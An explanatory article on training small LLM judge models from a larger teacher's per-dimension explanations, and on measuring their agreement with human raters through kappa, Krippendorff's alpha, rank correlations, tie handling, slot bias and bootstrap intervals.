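# Small judge models trained on a stronger model's dimension-by-dimension explanations, and their agreement with human raters

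## What a small judge model is and how it learns from a larger one

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the quality of another AI system's output, either by scoring one answer or by choosing between two. Researchers use judge models to compare AI systems, label data, and give feedback to a model in training. They often have the judge write a sentence or two about each aspect of quality before it gives its verdict. A large model can write these explanations for thousands of examples. Developers can then train a much smaller model on them, hoping that it will judge about as well for much less money.

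Suppose a newspaper reports that a city council voted 7–2 to close a bridge for eighteen months, that the repairs will cost $40 million, and that nearby shopkeepers object. Two AI systems write summaries of the article that both read smoothly. Summary A gets the vote and the closure right but leaves out the cost and the shopkeepers' objections. Summary B covers every point but wrongly describes the vote as unanimous.

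A dimension is one named aspect of quality. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, a study from Apple, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) had a large model comment on summaries under three dimensions: accuracy, coherence and coverage. Summary A is more accurate, Summary B has better coverage, and the two are equally coherent. Which summary is better overall depends on how much a reader minds a wrong vote count compared with a missing objection, so rereading the article won't settle it.

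Pointwise judging scores each answer on its own, so A might get a 4 and B a 3. Pairwise judging compares two answers and picks the better one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise judging when each answer needs its own score, and pairwise judging when only the order matters. Sometimes there is no second answer to compare, as in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), where the judge approves or blocks one step of a running system at a time. The company Atla, which describes its own small judge in *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), interviewed more than 100 users and found that they preferred absolute scores and that pairwise data was rare in industry.

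A human label is a rating or choice that a person made, which developers use either to train the judge or to test it.

### Why a model judges, and why a small one

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) needed 15,000 ratings for two modest test sets of 600 sentences each, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity. Older automatic measures cost almost nothing, but they mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, and Summary B would score well because its one mistake is a single word. Judge models are a middle option between human raters and these measures. In the same study, the average ratings of 240 judge set-ups differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. On individual sentences, though, the judges did noticeably worse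 on toxicity than on sentiment, and people also agreed less with one another about toxicity.

Most of this work has used frontier models, the most capable ones available, which usually run on their vendor's computers. The case for a small judge starts with the bill. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, write the cost of judging $N$ answers as

$$C = N(\alpha B_{\text{in}} + \beta B),$$

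where $B_{\text{in}}$ is the length of the prompt in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), $B$ is the length of the judge's output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the prices per token read and written. A smaller model lowers both prices. Explanations raise $B$, which looks like a problem for any judge that has to justify itself. Laddha and colleagues put the saving from a ten-token verdict over an 8,192-token one at nearly 800 times, but that holds only if the prompt costs next to nothing. With a 1,000-token prompt and output tokens at four times the price of input tokens, the saving is about 32 times. On the same assumptions, a 150-token explanation adds only about half to the cost of the ten-token verdict, so short comments on three dimensions are affordable.

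Speed matters most when something is waiting for the verdict, as with the judge that decides whether each step goes ahead. Privacy alone can determine the choice of judge. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests open models as judges for organisations that cannot send customer data to an outside service. Such an organisation can run a model internally if it fits on a single graphics processor, as the judges of up to 14 billion parameters in *SLMJury* do.

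Control over the judge's version also matters. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that replacing the judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured this effect by having adjacent versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, then comparing which proposals landed in the top 30%. Moving to the next version changed 37% of that selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a different, specific rationale for each one, so a person skimming its comments might well have missed the problem.

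Anyone who holds a model's weights can keep using the old version. A customer of an online service depends on the vendor, and some vendors' model names point to whatever version is current. It is less clear how often this causes trouble. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve hosted judges rescore a fixed set of essays at intervals during the study, and lists its own hypothesis of silent drift as refuted. That result covers one platform over one period, but it suggests that silent change is worth guarding against without assuming it has happened. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist for reporting on judges that includes the model's version and the date of access, which at least helps readers check later whether the model has changed.

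Without special training, the best of the sixteen small models in *SLMJury*, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time when marking answers correct or incorrect against a reference solution. A 3.8-billion-parameter relative was right 88.22% of the time. The models did less well at rating the quality of summaries, where the best rank correlation with human scores was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation. It seems that a competent small model can check an answer against a key with little extra training, while ratings of open-ended quality have much more room to improve through training.

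### Judges that write and judges that only score

A generative judge writes text, and the verdict is part of the text. A reward model in the narrow sense writes nothing. Its builders take a language model, remove the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and put in a regression head that outputs a single number. *PosterReward* (2026) credits this design to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback. (The literature often calls both kinds reward models, with "generative" or "discriminative" in front.)

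A generative judge can still produce a graded score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to let the judge write its explanation and then read off the log-probability it gives to the token that names answer A as the winner. According to *RRC* (2026), generative judges rank answers much better than number-only models with the same training data, but most of that advantage disappears when their probabilities serve as the score in another model's training. The paper's explanation is that learning to name the better answer does not teach a model how large the score should be. So a generative judge makes sense for ranking outputs or reading the reasons, but is a less obvious choice for numerical feedback.

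### How the student learns

The teacher is the larger model that writes the training explanations, and the student is the small model that trains on them. In the Apple study, the teacher for text was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with roughly 120 billion parameters, and the students had between 2 and 9 billion.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student on a prompt $x$ and a target text $y$ by adjusting its weights to lower $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which makes each token of the target more likely given the prompt and the tokens before it. The student learns to write the kind of text it is trained on, whether that is the teacher's comment on Summary B or a person's score.

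Preference optimization, usually direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on two texts for the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to widen the gap between their probabilities. The gap can widen even when both probabilities fall, so Atla added a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term that raises the probability of the chosen text. Atla trained its 8-billion-parameter judge this way on 577,000 examples in 16 hours, using eight high-end graphics processors.

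Reinforcement learning trains the student on text it writes itself, so it needs no target text. A reward function scores the text, and the update makes high-scoring text more likely. Ghari and colleagues reward an explanation according to the probability that a second small model, given that explanation, assigns to the rating a person gave.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a way to do any of these while training far fewer weights. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights to train instead of 16.8 million. Because adapters are small, one base model can use several. The Apple team trained one adapter to write explanations and another to turn them into ratings.

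### Three sources of supervision and three comparisons

A student can learn from the teacher's verdicts, the teacher's explanations, or human labels, and published methods combine these sources. Ghari and colleagues use explanations from the teacher and ratings from people. Atla takes the correct verdict from labels in public datasets and then prompts a generating model to argue for it, so that model's own judgment of the two answers has little influence.

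The sources also determine which comparisons are possible afterwards. The teacher's verdicts on summaries the student never saw in training let researchers compare the student with the teacher without using any human time. If the teacher's explanations include a score for each dimension, researchers can compare the two on each one, which might show that the student agrees with the teacher on accuracy but not on coverage. Without scores, only the wording of the explanations can be compared. Human labels on unseen summaries let researchers compare the student with humans and, if the teacher judges the same summaries, the teacher with humans.

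A student that usually agrees with its teacher can still be a better or worse judge than the teacher. Suppose the student picks the same summary as its teacher in 90% of pairs, and the teacher picks the same one as people in 70%. The student's agreement with people can then be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on whether the teacher was right or wrong in the pairs where they disagree. On news summaries, the Apple team's best student reached a rank correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, against 0.44 for its teacher. Unlike the teacher, the student had human ratings to learn from.

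Laddha and colleagues measure judges' agreement with people separately from their agreement with much larger models, and the two rankings differ. Phi-4 came first of sixteen in agreement with people and ninth in agreement with the larger models. The comparison with people used summaries and the comparison with larger models used conversations, so the task may explain part of the difference. Still, someone choosing a judge by its agreement with larger models would have passed over the one that agreed best with people.

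None of the three comparisons shows whether the human labels measure what the user cares about. The people who rated summaries for the dataset in the Apple study judged accuracy. A student that reproduced their ratings perfectly should prefer Summary A, but it would be a poor guide for an editor who cares most about completeness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries. The original raters had a written definition of fluency and compared five summaries side by side. Of three later papers that tested judge models against those ratings, one gave its judge no definition of fluency and another used its own.

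### How often researchers check a judge against people

*Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a survey of papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, found that 254 of 3,334 papers on text generation (7.6%) compared an LLM judge's results with human ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff write instead that fewer than 8% of studies with an LLM judge explicitly validate it against human judgment. The abstract's wording, "<8% of papers comparing the two", is easy to misread this way, but many of the 3,334 papers used no judge at all. Translation papers make up a quarter of the total, and only 31 of them used one. Among the 433 papers that had both human and judge results, 58.7% compared them. The share among all papers with a judge is between these two percentages, because papers without human ratings have nothing to compare their judge with.

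Even the more favorable figure is poor, because it leaves 179 papers that had results from both people and a judge but did not explicitly compare them. According to *Order in the Evaluation Court*, the use of judge models has risen steeply since 2023 without a matching rise in human validation. Some researchers may have relied on an earlier validation of the same judge, which this count would miss.

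The survey also used language models to read the papers. Human annotators checked a sample of 110 papers and agreed with the extraction about 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge, and 90% on whether it included human evaluation. A single model determined in a later step whether a paper compared the two. The human check did not cover that step, so the count of 254 has not been verified by a person.

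## How agreement between a judge and human raters is calculated

Researchers collect verdicts from the judge and from human raters on the same items, then measure how closely they match. The right measure depends on the form of the verdict, because a choice between two summaries, a score from 1 to 5 and a ranking of four answers can be wrong in different ways. The same formulas can also compare a student model with its teacher.

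### Choices between two answers

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither of them read the summaries. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

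Suppose a newer system wrote Summary A and an older system wrote Summary B for each of 100 news articles. The judge and the human both choose A on 84 pairs and both choose B on 4. On 6 pairs only the judge chooses A, and on another 6 only the human does. Raw agreement is 88%. Each chooses A 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If they instead both choose A on 44 pairs and both choose B on 44, with the same 12 disagreements, raw agreement is still 88%, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.76.

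The same judgments can produce both sets of counts. If the researcher puts the newer system's summary first in half of the pairs and second in the other half, and records each verdict as "first" or "second", the 88 agreements divide into 44 for "first" and 44 for "second", and kappa more than doubles.

The lower figure is useful if the researcher wants to know when the older system did better. The human preferred the older system's summary ten times, and the judge agreed in only four of those cases. A judge that always chose the newer system would agree with the human on 90% of pairs, more than the real judge did, but its kappa would be 0. The higher figure makes more sense if the judge is used to pick the better of two summaries in no particular order.

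Published results show the same effect. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but their kappa was only 0.067. Nearly every label was "correct", so chance agreement must have been about 92%. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of AI judges. On 1,180 comparisons where the trained model's answer usually beat the reference answer, two judges agreed 90.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions where the answers were more evenly matched, two judges agreed 70.6% of the time but had a higher kappa of 0.49.

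Comparisons between judges and people vary in the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between its judge and human annotators, with a kappa of 0.71. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Verbal labels for kappa don't help much because papers use them differently. *EUDAIMONIA* calls its 0.71 substantial, while *AdversaBench* (2026) counts anything from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

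*AdversaBench* also warns that kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates, even if the judges agree on the hard cases. A common remedy is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which fixes chance agreement at one half for two labels and so equals $2p_o - 1$. PABAK is 0.76 for both versions of the worked example. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports PABAK together with Gwet's AC1. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is low when one label dominates, and AC1 would be 0.85 for the first version.

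Neither is a good replacement for kappa. PABAK is just raw agreement rescaled, and the lazy judge would score higher than the real one on both measures, with 0.80 and 0.89. Publishing the four counts is better, because readers can calculate any of these figures from them.

In the extreme case where the human's preferred answer always comes first, raw agreement and chance agreement both equal the rate at which the judge picks the first answer, so kappa is zero for every judge, however good. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and expected kappas of 0.05 or less on RewardBench, a benchmark that lists the preferred answer first. After they randomized the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

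### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. That is fine for unordered categories but wasteful for scores. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

The term $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that the judge scored $i$ and the human scored $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses this version for a graded score and reports agreement of 0.84 between its judge and the combined ratings of five experts. Only two of the 135 scores were more than one level apart.

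Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from anywhere in the data. For categories, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel in which each person rated only some of the summaries.

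For two raters and unordered categories, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, although Norman and colleagues write that they coincide. Alpha pools the two raters' labels before calculating chance disagreement and makes a small correction for sample size, so the first version of the worked example gives an alpha of 0.34 and a kappa of 0.33. The gap grows if one rater uses a label much more often than the other.

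Alpha measures agreement only among the raters included in the calculation. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.867 on 250 answers, above the customary threshold of 0.80, but all four raters were AI models. For the human check, four people rated how appropriate one model's judgments were. This is probably an easier test to pass than comparing the model's judgments with scores that people gave independently.

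### Rankings

Sometimes only the order of the scores matters, for instance when a developer wants the best of several summaries. Spearman's rho compares the rank that the judge gives each item with the rank that people give it. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. If there are ties, each tied item gets the average of the ranks they share, and rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks.

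A judge that scores every summary exactly one point below the human has a perfect Spearman's rho, even though it never gives the same score as the human. The difference doesn't affect which summary ranks best, but it would matter to an editor who publishes everything scored 4 or higher. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges for both correlation and agreement with human scores. It found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also had a kappa similar to that between humans. Yang and colleagues, whose judges start at 1.7 billion parameters, use accuracy, kappa and rho together because they treat reliability as having several parts that one score cannot cover.

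Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of items. A pair is concordant if the judge and the human put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $n_0 = n(n-1)/2$ pairs in total, the two common versions are

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n_0}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of pairs that the judge ties and $n_2$ is the number that the human ties. With no ties, the two are equal.

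Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, give a small example of how they come apart. The correct order of three answers is a, b, c, and a judge that can only accept or reject accepts a and b. It gets two pairs right (a over c, b over c) and ties the third. Tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b is $2/\sqrt{2 \times 3}$, or 0.82, because the tied pair shrinks the number it divides by. (Spearman's rho would be higher still, at 0.87.)

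The judge cannot separate a from b, so a developer who uses it to find the best answer has to choose between them at random. Half the time this gives the correct order, with a tau of 1. Otherwise a and b are reversed, and tau is 1/3. The average is 0.67, the same as tau-a, so tau-a is the more accurate measure when the judge is used to choose the best answer.

Tau-a can misrank judges when the human raters also tie some items. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes two automatic metrics, one that gets 14 of 15 pairs right, including ties, and one that gets only 9. The existing versions of tau score the better metric about the same as the other or even lower, because none of them gives credit for a correctly predicted tie. When human ties are common and meaningful, the share of pairs the judge gets right, including ties, is a better measure.

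The same paper found that rounding a metric's scores into a few wide buckets can raise its correlation considerably. This is partly because correlation is undefined for a group of answers with identical scores, so the group is left out of the average. A judge that accepts all three summaries of an article would benefit in the same way if the researcher averaged tau-b over articles.

### How the verdict scale affects ties

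Gondara and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the scale matters. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers, and had three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) score each one in five formats. In the three pointwise formats, the judge rated each answer on its own: accept or reject, 1 to 5, or 0 to 100. In the anchored format, it compared each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt. In the tournament format, it compared each pair of answers to the same prompt once.

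The study compared the judges' scores with GPT-4's and used no human labels, so it shows only how closely the scores in each format match another model's. The judges also gave verdicts without explanations, and a judge that reasons through each dimension first might distribute its scores differently.

The ranges below cover the three judges.

| Format | Chance that two answers get the same score | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Tau-b | Tau-a |
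|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.50–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 0.46–0.55 | 0.16–0.22 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 0.36–0.53 | 0.22–0.34 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 0.40–0.52 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Anchored | 0.26–0.37 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 0.13–0.40 | 0.09–0.32 |
| Tournament | 0.04–0.07 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 0.04–0.34 | 0.04–0.30 |

The number of effective levels is one divided by the chance that two random answers get the same score. If that chance is one in seven, the judge separates answers about as finely as if it used seven levels equally often. The 0-to-100 scale has 7 to 10 effective levels by this measure, or up to about 12 by a related measure that gives more weight to rare scores. That is two to three times the resolution of a 1-to-5 scale, although it has twenty times as many numbers. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 scores and strongly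 favored multiples of five. DeepSeek gave one of just four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) 70% of the time.

The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie rates, and the choice of judge for less than 1%. The effect of the format is partly arithmetic, since a judge with only two possible verdicts must tie at least half the time.

For DeepSeek, accept-or-reject had the highest tau-b of the five formats, but it had the lowest tau-a and was the worst at finding GPT-4's top answer. It found that answer in 50.5% of prompts, compared with 60.7% for the 0-to-100 scale and 35.7% for a random pick.

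Pooling answers from different prompts can also mislead. DeepSeek's tournament scores had a pooled Spearman correlation of 0.28 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.64 for accept-or-reject, yet the tournament found the top answer slightly more often. A tournament score only compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt, so the best answer in a weak group can score as high as the best in a strong one. If the judge is used to choose among answers to one prompt, the correlation should be calculated within each prompt and then averaged.

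To see whether the format matters in practice, the team used DeepSeek's scores to select training data and trained 66 versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The team's selections differed greatly between formats. When it kept the top 10%, any two selections shared on average only 2% of their combined examples. Four other AI judges then evaluated the trained models on 300 new prompts. Models trained on selected data often beat those trained on random data, most clearly when the team kept half of the prompts. No format beat another under more than one of the four judges.

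This null result doesn't rule out a small difference. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.03 to 0.05 in win rate, and accept-or-reject did worse than the 1-to-5 scale in all 12 comparisons. The result is also weak evidence about judges whose scores are the final product, because users see those judges' ties directly. The authors recommend a 1-to-5 or 0-to-100 scale over accept-or-reject, which seems sensible because the finer scales require almost nothing extra.

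### Slot bias

A pairwise judge may favor the first or second answer regardless of content. Gondara and colleagues measured this slot bias by having each judge compare 500 answers with their anchors in both orders, scoring each verdict from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let $q$ be the judge's preference for the answer itself and $b$ its preference for the first slot. Then

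$$v_{\text{first}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{second}} = -q + b,$$

depending on which slot the answer is in. The average of the two verdicts is $b$, and half the difference is $q$.

DeepSeek and Qwen both had a $b$ of −0.33, a mild preference for the second slot. Nemotron had a $b$ of +0.89, a strong preference for the first. The direction of the bias depends on the judge, so no fixed correction would work for all three. After the team removed the bias, Nemotron's preferences were also only weakly related to quality. Their correlation with GPT-4's scores was 0.10, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.37 for Qwen.

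An easier test is to have the judge compare an answer with itself, but this can miss position bias. DeepSeek called 95.8% of identical pairs a tie and Qwen 99.6%, yet both favored the second position when the answers differed. Only Nemotron clearly failed the test, calling 42.3% of identical pairs a tie.

Slot bias also hurt the tournament's results. The answer listed earlier always went in the first slot, so the first answer on the list was never in the second slot and the last was never in the first. In prompts with four answers, DeepSeek picked the last one on the list 44.6% of the time and Nemotron picked the first one 67.5% of the time, against the 25% expected if position made no difference. The tournament's poor results are therefore partly due to how the answers were ordered, and don't show that pairwise judging is worse in general.

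Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured slot bias as how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. If a judge never ties, a bias of 0.192 means that its choice changed with the order on at least 38% of pairs. Qwen 3 was also the most repeatable of the 16 judges they tested for consistency, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It gave nearly the same verdicts every time, including the biased ones, so repeating a run in the same order does not reveal slot bias.

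The standard precaution against position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If the same answer wins both times, it wins the comparison, and if the verdict changes, the researcher records a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. It also creates ties where the judge picked a winner both times, so the agreement figure depends more on how ties are counted.

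### Agreement when ties are allowed

When a judge can choose A, B or a tie, exact agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Directional agreement leaves out every item that either of them called a tie and measures how often they chose the same winner on the rest.

Han, Cho and Bak (2026) report both measures in *MindTailor* for replies to people in emotional distress, running each comparison three times in each order. The experts had scored and ranked the replies instead of comparing them in pairs, so the team converted their ratings into wins, losses and ties. Using the experts' average scores, the team found that one judge, GPT-4o-mini, had 0.64 exact and 0.74 directional agreement with the experts. Using the experts' overall rankings, they got 0.57 and 0.66 for the same judge, while exact agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 0.60 to 0.49.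 The method of converting ratings into pairwise labels can evidently affect agreement as much as the choice of judge.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, also ran both orders and used a more lenient measure for research proposals. Their "non-contradiction" rate counts every case except those where the judge and the human chose opposite winners. It was 90.0–92.7%, while exact agreement was 63.7–65.0%. In most cases without exact agreement, either the judge or the human chose a tie and the other chose a winner.

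Suppose a judge and a human compare 100 pairs of summaries. They choose the same winner on 50, both call a tie on 14, choose opposite winners on 8, and only one of them calls a tie on the other 28. Exact agreement is 64%, directional agreement is 50 out of 58 (86%), and non-contradiction is 92%. A judge that always called a tie would have a non-contradiction rate of 100%, and a judge that called a tie whenever a pair was difficult could raise its directional agreement without judging any better. If only one of the three rates is reported, exact agreement is the safest, and it should be accompanied by the number of ties the judge and the human each called.

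Mixing these measures can also exaggerate the effect of correcting for chance. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement of 0.79–0.85 and kappas of 0.38–0.51 for their 21 judges. Chance agreement is too low to explain the gap, although they attribute it to that. They describe the three labels as balanced, which makes chance agreement about one third, so a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.78. A more likely reason is that their raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. At the same level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65% on all pairs, close to the exact agreement found by Han and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues.

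Sometimes a tie is the right verdict. Zhao and colleagues built pairs of answers with the same content, where only one answer displayed citations. GPT-5.5 should have called a tie, but on one set of questions it chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference.

The stricter instructions made judges less accurate on other pairs, where both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs, but judges given the stricter instructions began to call many of them ties. Accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer stayed at 93% or higher, so a test with only clear errors would not have revealed the problem. Using one call to strip the citation formatting and a second to compare the remaining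 text restored the correct choice in 96.5–100% of cases. Anyone adjusting a judge's instructions should therefore count ties separately for pairs that people consider equal and pairs where people have a clear preference.

### Whether one judge agrees better than another

In *Judge's Verdict*, the open model gpt-oss-20b has a kappa of 0.765 with human raters, and the larger gpt-oss-120b has 0.756. This gap of 0.009 doesn't show that the smaller model is the better judge, because it could easily come from the particular 1,994 items in the test. In Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench ranking, neighboring judges differ by an average of only 0.6 percentage points of kappa.

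A bootstrap estimates how much such a gap would vary with a different sample of items. The researcher draws items at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some items appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then calculates the difference between the two judges' agreement with the human labels on this sample, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If it includes zero, the data don't show which judge agrees better with people.

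Both judges need to be scored on the same draws, because the uncertainty in the difference between them depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Their agreement rates alone don't show this. Suppose that one judge matches the human on 160 of 200 pairs (80%) and another on 150 (75%). Their separate 95% intervals are roughly 74–86% and 69–81%, which can overlap even when one judge is probably better. If only the first judge was right on 15 pairs and only the second on 5, the interval for the difference is about 1 to 9 points, and the first judge is probably better. If those numbers were 30 and 20, the difference would still be 5 points, but the interval would run from about −2 to 12.

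This is also the right test for comparing a student with its teacher. The Apple team's best student did slightly better than its teacher, and a paired interval on the same summaries would show how certain that lead is.

The unit of the draw also matters. If several pairs come from the same news article, their errors are probably related, so the researcher should draw whole articles. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* draws whole submissions for one of its scores for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues draw whole pairs, 2,000 times, which keeps the two orders of a pair together. The bootstrap in *The Format is the Filter* draws both prompts and training runs, but it compares the trained models, not two judges' agreement with people.

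A bootstrap fails when agreement is perfect or nearly perfect. If a judge matches the human on all 100 pairs, every bootstrap sample also has 100% agreement, so the interval has zero width. For proportions near 0% or 100%, Zhao and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which would give about 96% to 100% here. Neither method accounts for the possibility that a different panel of people would have given different labels.

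## What a dimension-level explanation contains and how the teacher writes it

A dimension-level explanation gives a short justification for each dimension, usually with a score, before the verdict. For the two summaries of the bridge story, scored from 1 to 5, a teacher might write this:

| Dimension | Justification | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Summary A reports the 7–2 vote and the eighteen-month closure correctly. Summary B calls the vote unanimous, although two members voted against. | 5 | 3 |
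| Coherence | Both summaries start with the decision and read smoothly. | 4 | 4 |
| Coverage | Summary A leaves out the $40 million cost and the shopkeepers' objections. Summary B includes every main point. | 2 | 5 |

Verdict: Summary A. Summary B is more complete, but it misreports the council's decision, which is the main news in the article.

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same layout for AI-generated images. The teacher first describes what the user asked for. Then, for each of up to four dimensions, it writes a justification, scores each image and picks a winner. It finishes with a summary. In pointwise judging, the explanation covers one answer and the verdict is an overall score.

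Other kinds of output leave out part of this. Scores alone (5, 4, 2 for A and 3, 4, 5 for B) show that B lost points for accuracy, but not that the vote count was the reason. The essay judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* returned only numbers, five for each Portuguese essay. An overall critique gives reasons for the verdict but can skip a dimension, so a critique of A might point out the missing cost but not mention accuracy. A chain of thought is free text in which a model works towards an answer, and it can cover the dimensions in any order, change course or skip some of them.

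A rubric or checklist describes what a good answer needs, while an explanation describes how a particular answer performed. For example, "The summary reports the vote correctly" belongs in a rubric, and "Summary B calls the vote unanimous" belongs in an explanation. A judge can use both. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes a rubric, and the teacher then uses it to write justifications for a pair of answers.

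### Earlier explanations from models and people

Teacher-written explanations became common in 2023 with two datasets that GPT-4 annotated. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a short rationale for each score. The Feedback Collection, which was used to train the Prometheus judges, has 100,000 examples of written feedback. Each example applies one custom rubric and ends in one score, so the feedback is closer to an overall critique. GPT-4 also wrote many of the answers to fit a score chosen in advance, then wrote feedback justifying that score.

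HelpSteer3 has feedback written by people. Ghari and colleagues, who added it to their training data for one experiment, describe it as text about how helpful each answer is, without numerical ratings. The person puts the answer in one of five levels of helpfulness in the first line, then gives the reasons. Ghari and colleagues converted the level to a score from 1 to 5.

A person writing about Summary A might call it mostly helpful, note the missing cost and stop there. The reader can't tell whether the person checked coherence and found no problem or never thought about it. A teacher with a fixed template fills in every dimension, which makes its explanations easier to compare, but it also has to write something about coherence when there is nothing useful to add. The advantage of the human feedback is that the person who gave the rating also gave the reasons. (People can rationalize too,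 of course.)

### Choosing the dimensions

The simplest way to set the dimensions is to choose them by hand. Wang and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on the common failures of image generators. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Kong, Tan and colleagues at Netflix had writing experts define the criteria for short messages that tell members why they might like a title. Human raters follow the experts' guidelines, and the judges' rubrics start from the same text.

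If a dataset already has human ratings, its rating guidelines are a natural source of dimensions. *LLM Judges as Raters* used the five official competencies of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Using the guidelines keeps the judge's dimensions close to what the raters were supposed to assess.

The teacher can also choose the criteria. Ghari and colleagues prompted theirs to extract a few for each dataset. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) had a teacher write new criteria for every instruction, 4.9 on average. The teacher wrote them before seeing any answers, because criteria based on comparing answers can miss what the answers have in common. If both summaries left out how long the bridge would be closed, a teacher looking for differences between them would have no reason to write a criterion about it.

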